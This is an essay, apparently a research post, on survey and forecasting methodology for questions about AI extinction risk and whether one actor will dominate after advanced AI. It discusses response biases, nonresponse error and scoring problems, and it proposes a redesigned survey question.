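Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and it isn't clear that "1 in X" answers are better. The choice between percentages and "1 in X" probably matters most for polarity forecasts that are already close to zero, such as the 7% median on Metaculus for one AI company dominating the world economy.

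The number of options also affects the answers. People usually give a higher total when a survey lists the ways something could happen than when it asks about the whole, an effect psychologists call unpacking. A respondent might put "several actors share power" at 60%, but then give 35% to rival states, 30% to rival companies and 25% to rival AI systems, for a total of 90%. Each description brings to mind possibilities that the general question didn't. This may partly explain why the three ratings in Kilian's survey added up to 153.

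Making the answers add to 100% prevents impossible totals, but it creates another problem. People who are unsure tend to start by dividing the total equally among the options and then adjust too little. In a simple model of this, a person's answer is

$$\text{answer} = w \times \frac{k}{n} + (1-w) \times p$$

where $p$ is their real belief, $k$ of the $n$ options are unipolar, and $w$ is the weight on equal division. For someone who believes a unipolar outcome has a 20% chance, with $w = 0.3$, the answers would be:

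| Options on the form | Total for unipolar outcomes |
|---|---|
| One unipolar, three multipolar | 21.5% |
| One unipolar, one multipolar | 29% |
| Three unipolar, one multipolar | 36.5% |

AI Impacts also asked every respondent to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first of the three extinction questions, even though that question didn't assume that HLMI would exist. Respondents may have given "extremely bad" a lower probability because they had to consider four other outcomes, but the two questions also describe somewhat different events.

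Some people also distort the results by answering 50% when they have no idea. If 30% of respondents do this and the rest average 10%, the overall mean is 22% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%). The median is less affected as long as fewer than half of respondents do this. Asking whether AI will leave one dominant actor or many is especially likely to draw such answers because the question seems to have two possible answers. A separate "no view" option would help.

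Verbal scales make these effects harder to detect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, "unlikely" meant 10–40% in the question about whether AI would truthfully explain its decisions, but the question about the intelligence explosion divided its scale into five equal bands of about 20 points. A chart in the journal version of the paper pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%, presumably by mistake.

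Scales of concern don't measure likelihood alone. Grace and colleagues point out that people might consider a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. In their survey, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, but this isn't evidence that 73% expect AI to entrench dictatorships.

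People can give incoherent answers even on a clear numerical scale. About 200 of the 2,752 researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions about dates gave at least one event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. That is impossible, because anything that happens by the earlier date has also happened by the later one.

### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a public event at Harvard University a version of AI Impacts' first extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be more worried than most, but this may not explain the whole gap. The Harvard form also offered bands instead of a blank for any number, added a qualification about "unimpeded" AI development,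 and came more than two years after the survey of researchers. The polls of forum readers on polarity also relied on self-selected respondents, and there is no large survey to compare them with.

A low response rate can cause bias even when the surveyor chooses whom to invite. The error in an average is

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population that answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinions in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between holding an opinion and answering the survey. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect one dominant actor ($\sigma = 0.5$), 15% of them answer, and the correlation is only 0.05. The survey would then be wrong by

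$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.85}{0.15}} \times 0.5 \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

With 2,778 answers, the usual margin of error would be only about two points. Inviting more people wouldn't reduce the error from nonresponse if 15% of them still answered. If only 1% of the population took part, as might happen in a forum poll, the same correlation between people's views and whether they answer would cause an error of 25 points.

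AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. When Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the EA Forum, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several critics in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that it overrepresented junior researchers with less email to answer. Others were suspicious of the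 organization's funding from groups linked to effective altruism.

Selection may also bias surveys in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

AI Impacts made several checks:

- **Leaving early.** Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.
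- **Skipping questions.** About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Even if the missing people were all among the least worried, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers, which was still 5%.
- **Who was missing.** The team looked up 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.
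- **Prior interest.** Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about them little or very little, the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

The last check is the most convincing evidence against the claim that worried researchers inflated the result. It is less useful for ruling out that people like Dietterich skipped the survey, since they would be missing from every subgroup. Grace knows of a few such cases but thinks they are rare. In 2024, she let people who declined explain why, and two of the 12 who did gave reasons related to their views on AI.

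These checks also don't carry over to questions about polarity. The shortage of industry researchers made little difference to the extinction results, because industry and academic respondents had the same median. It could matter a lot for a question on whether one company will pull ahead, since people inside the companies know more about how large the current leads are and may also have a stake in the answer.

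A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100 instead of $50. If 40% answered, this would cost about $160,000, compared with the roughly $139,000 AI Impacts paid. The square root in the error formula would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, halving the bias for a given correlation.

Some surveys can't report an overall response rate. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts by email or through a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 respondents came through a public form or professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations.

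Respondents' community also affects their answers, but not consistently. MIRI staff gave much higher estimates of AI risk than other safety researchers, and Field and colleagues found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, however, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were hard to tell apart. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The gap between experts and the public was much clearer.

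Anonymity may matter more for questions about polarity than for questions about dates. A researcher who says in public that one AI company will dominate the world invites questions about which company, especially if she works for one. Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure. One participant in the 2020 survey of safety researchers remembered feeling uneasy about assigning 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. A surveyor could measure the effect of anonymity by promising it to a random half of the sample.

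### Why a polarity forecast can hardly be scored

Forecasters usually learn how good they are by comparing predictions with results, often using the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Metaculus' 33% forecast of a singleton would score 0.11 if no singleton forms and 0.45 if one does. We couldn't tell from either score whether 33% was a sensible forecast, because the world will have only one transition to advanced AI. It takes about 180 resolved questions to reliably distinguish events that happen 60% of the time from those that happen 70% of the time.

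Even that single result may never arrive. If dominance has to be permanent, no date is late enough to confirm it. If an AI takes over and kills everyone, nobody will be there to resolve the question, and a dictatorship could simply forbid the website to do so. These problems mostly affect "yes" outcomes, so people who forecast for points or money have a reason to go too low. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance of one dominant actor, but in half of those cases nobody would ever record the result. Counting only the cases that get a score, the best forecast is

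$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.60} = 25\%$$

A good record on short-term AI forecasts is little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, all resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) did about equally well overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later. Forecasts of how many months the leading AI company will be ahead of its nearest rival would at least test a belief that matters for whether one actor or many will hold power.

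### A polarity question that avoids these faults

Here is a draft of a question that a survey could use:

> Assume that before 2040, AI systems become able to do all AI research and development without human help. What is the probability of each of these outcomes? Your answers must add to 100%. If you have no view, say so instead.
>
> 1. One actor dominates throughout 2049.
> 2. No actor does, but people or working AI systems still exist at the end of 2049.
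> 3. Neither people nor working AI systems exist at the end of 2049.
>
> An actor is a person, organization, state or AI system, or any group of these that obeys a single decision-making body. Copies of an AI system that pursue the same goals count as one actor. An actor dominates if it can stop all others on Earth from using armed force and from building advanced AI, even if they work together.

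Each part is there to repair a fault in an earlier survey or definition:

| Part of the question | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|
| A person, organization, state or AI system | Some definitions of a singleton exclude a government with obedient AIs |
| A single decision-making body | Emerj's "unite or fragment" confused the number of AI systems with the number of powers |
| Armed force and advanced AI | "Dominant" can mean no more than a large market share |
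| Even if they work together | Manifold's market counts an AI that is stronger than any one government but weaker than an alliance |
| Throughout 2049 | Kilian's "centralized" option required only that one organization have the system first |
| Before 2040 | Without a condition, views about when AI will arrive affect the answer |
| Three options that add to 100% | Kilian's ratings added up to 153 |
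| "What is the probability" | The institute's panel forecast votes, and EA Forum readers argued over what "will" meant |
| "No view" | People who don't know often say 50% |

Respondents should also give the probability of the condition. Multiplying it by each respondent's probability for the first outcome gives their estimate of the chance that AI automates its own research before 2040 and one actor then dominates. A follow-up question could ask them to divide the first outcome's probability among a world authority that most states joined by agreement, any other actor under human control, and AI systems that no human controls. These options should come second because listing three unipolar outcomes in the first question would probably raise their total probability.

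Forecasts still can't be scored if the third outcome happens, or if the dominant actor suppresses the result. The question also needs testing before anyone relies on it. AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, and doing the same here would show whether people understand "dominates" as the definition intends. A random half of the full sample could then see the second outcome split into "two to five leading actors" and "more than five". The difference between the halves would measure how much the list of options affects the forecast.
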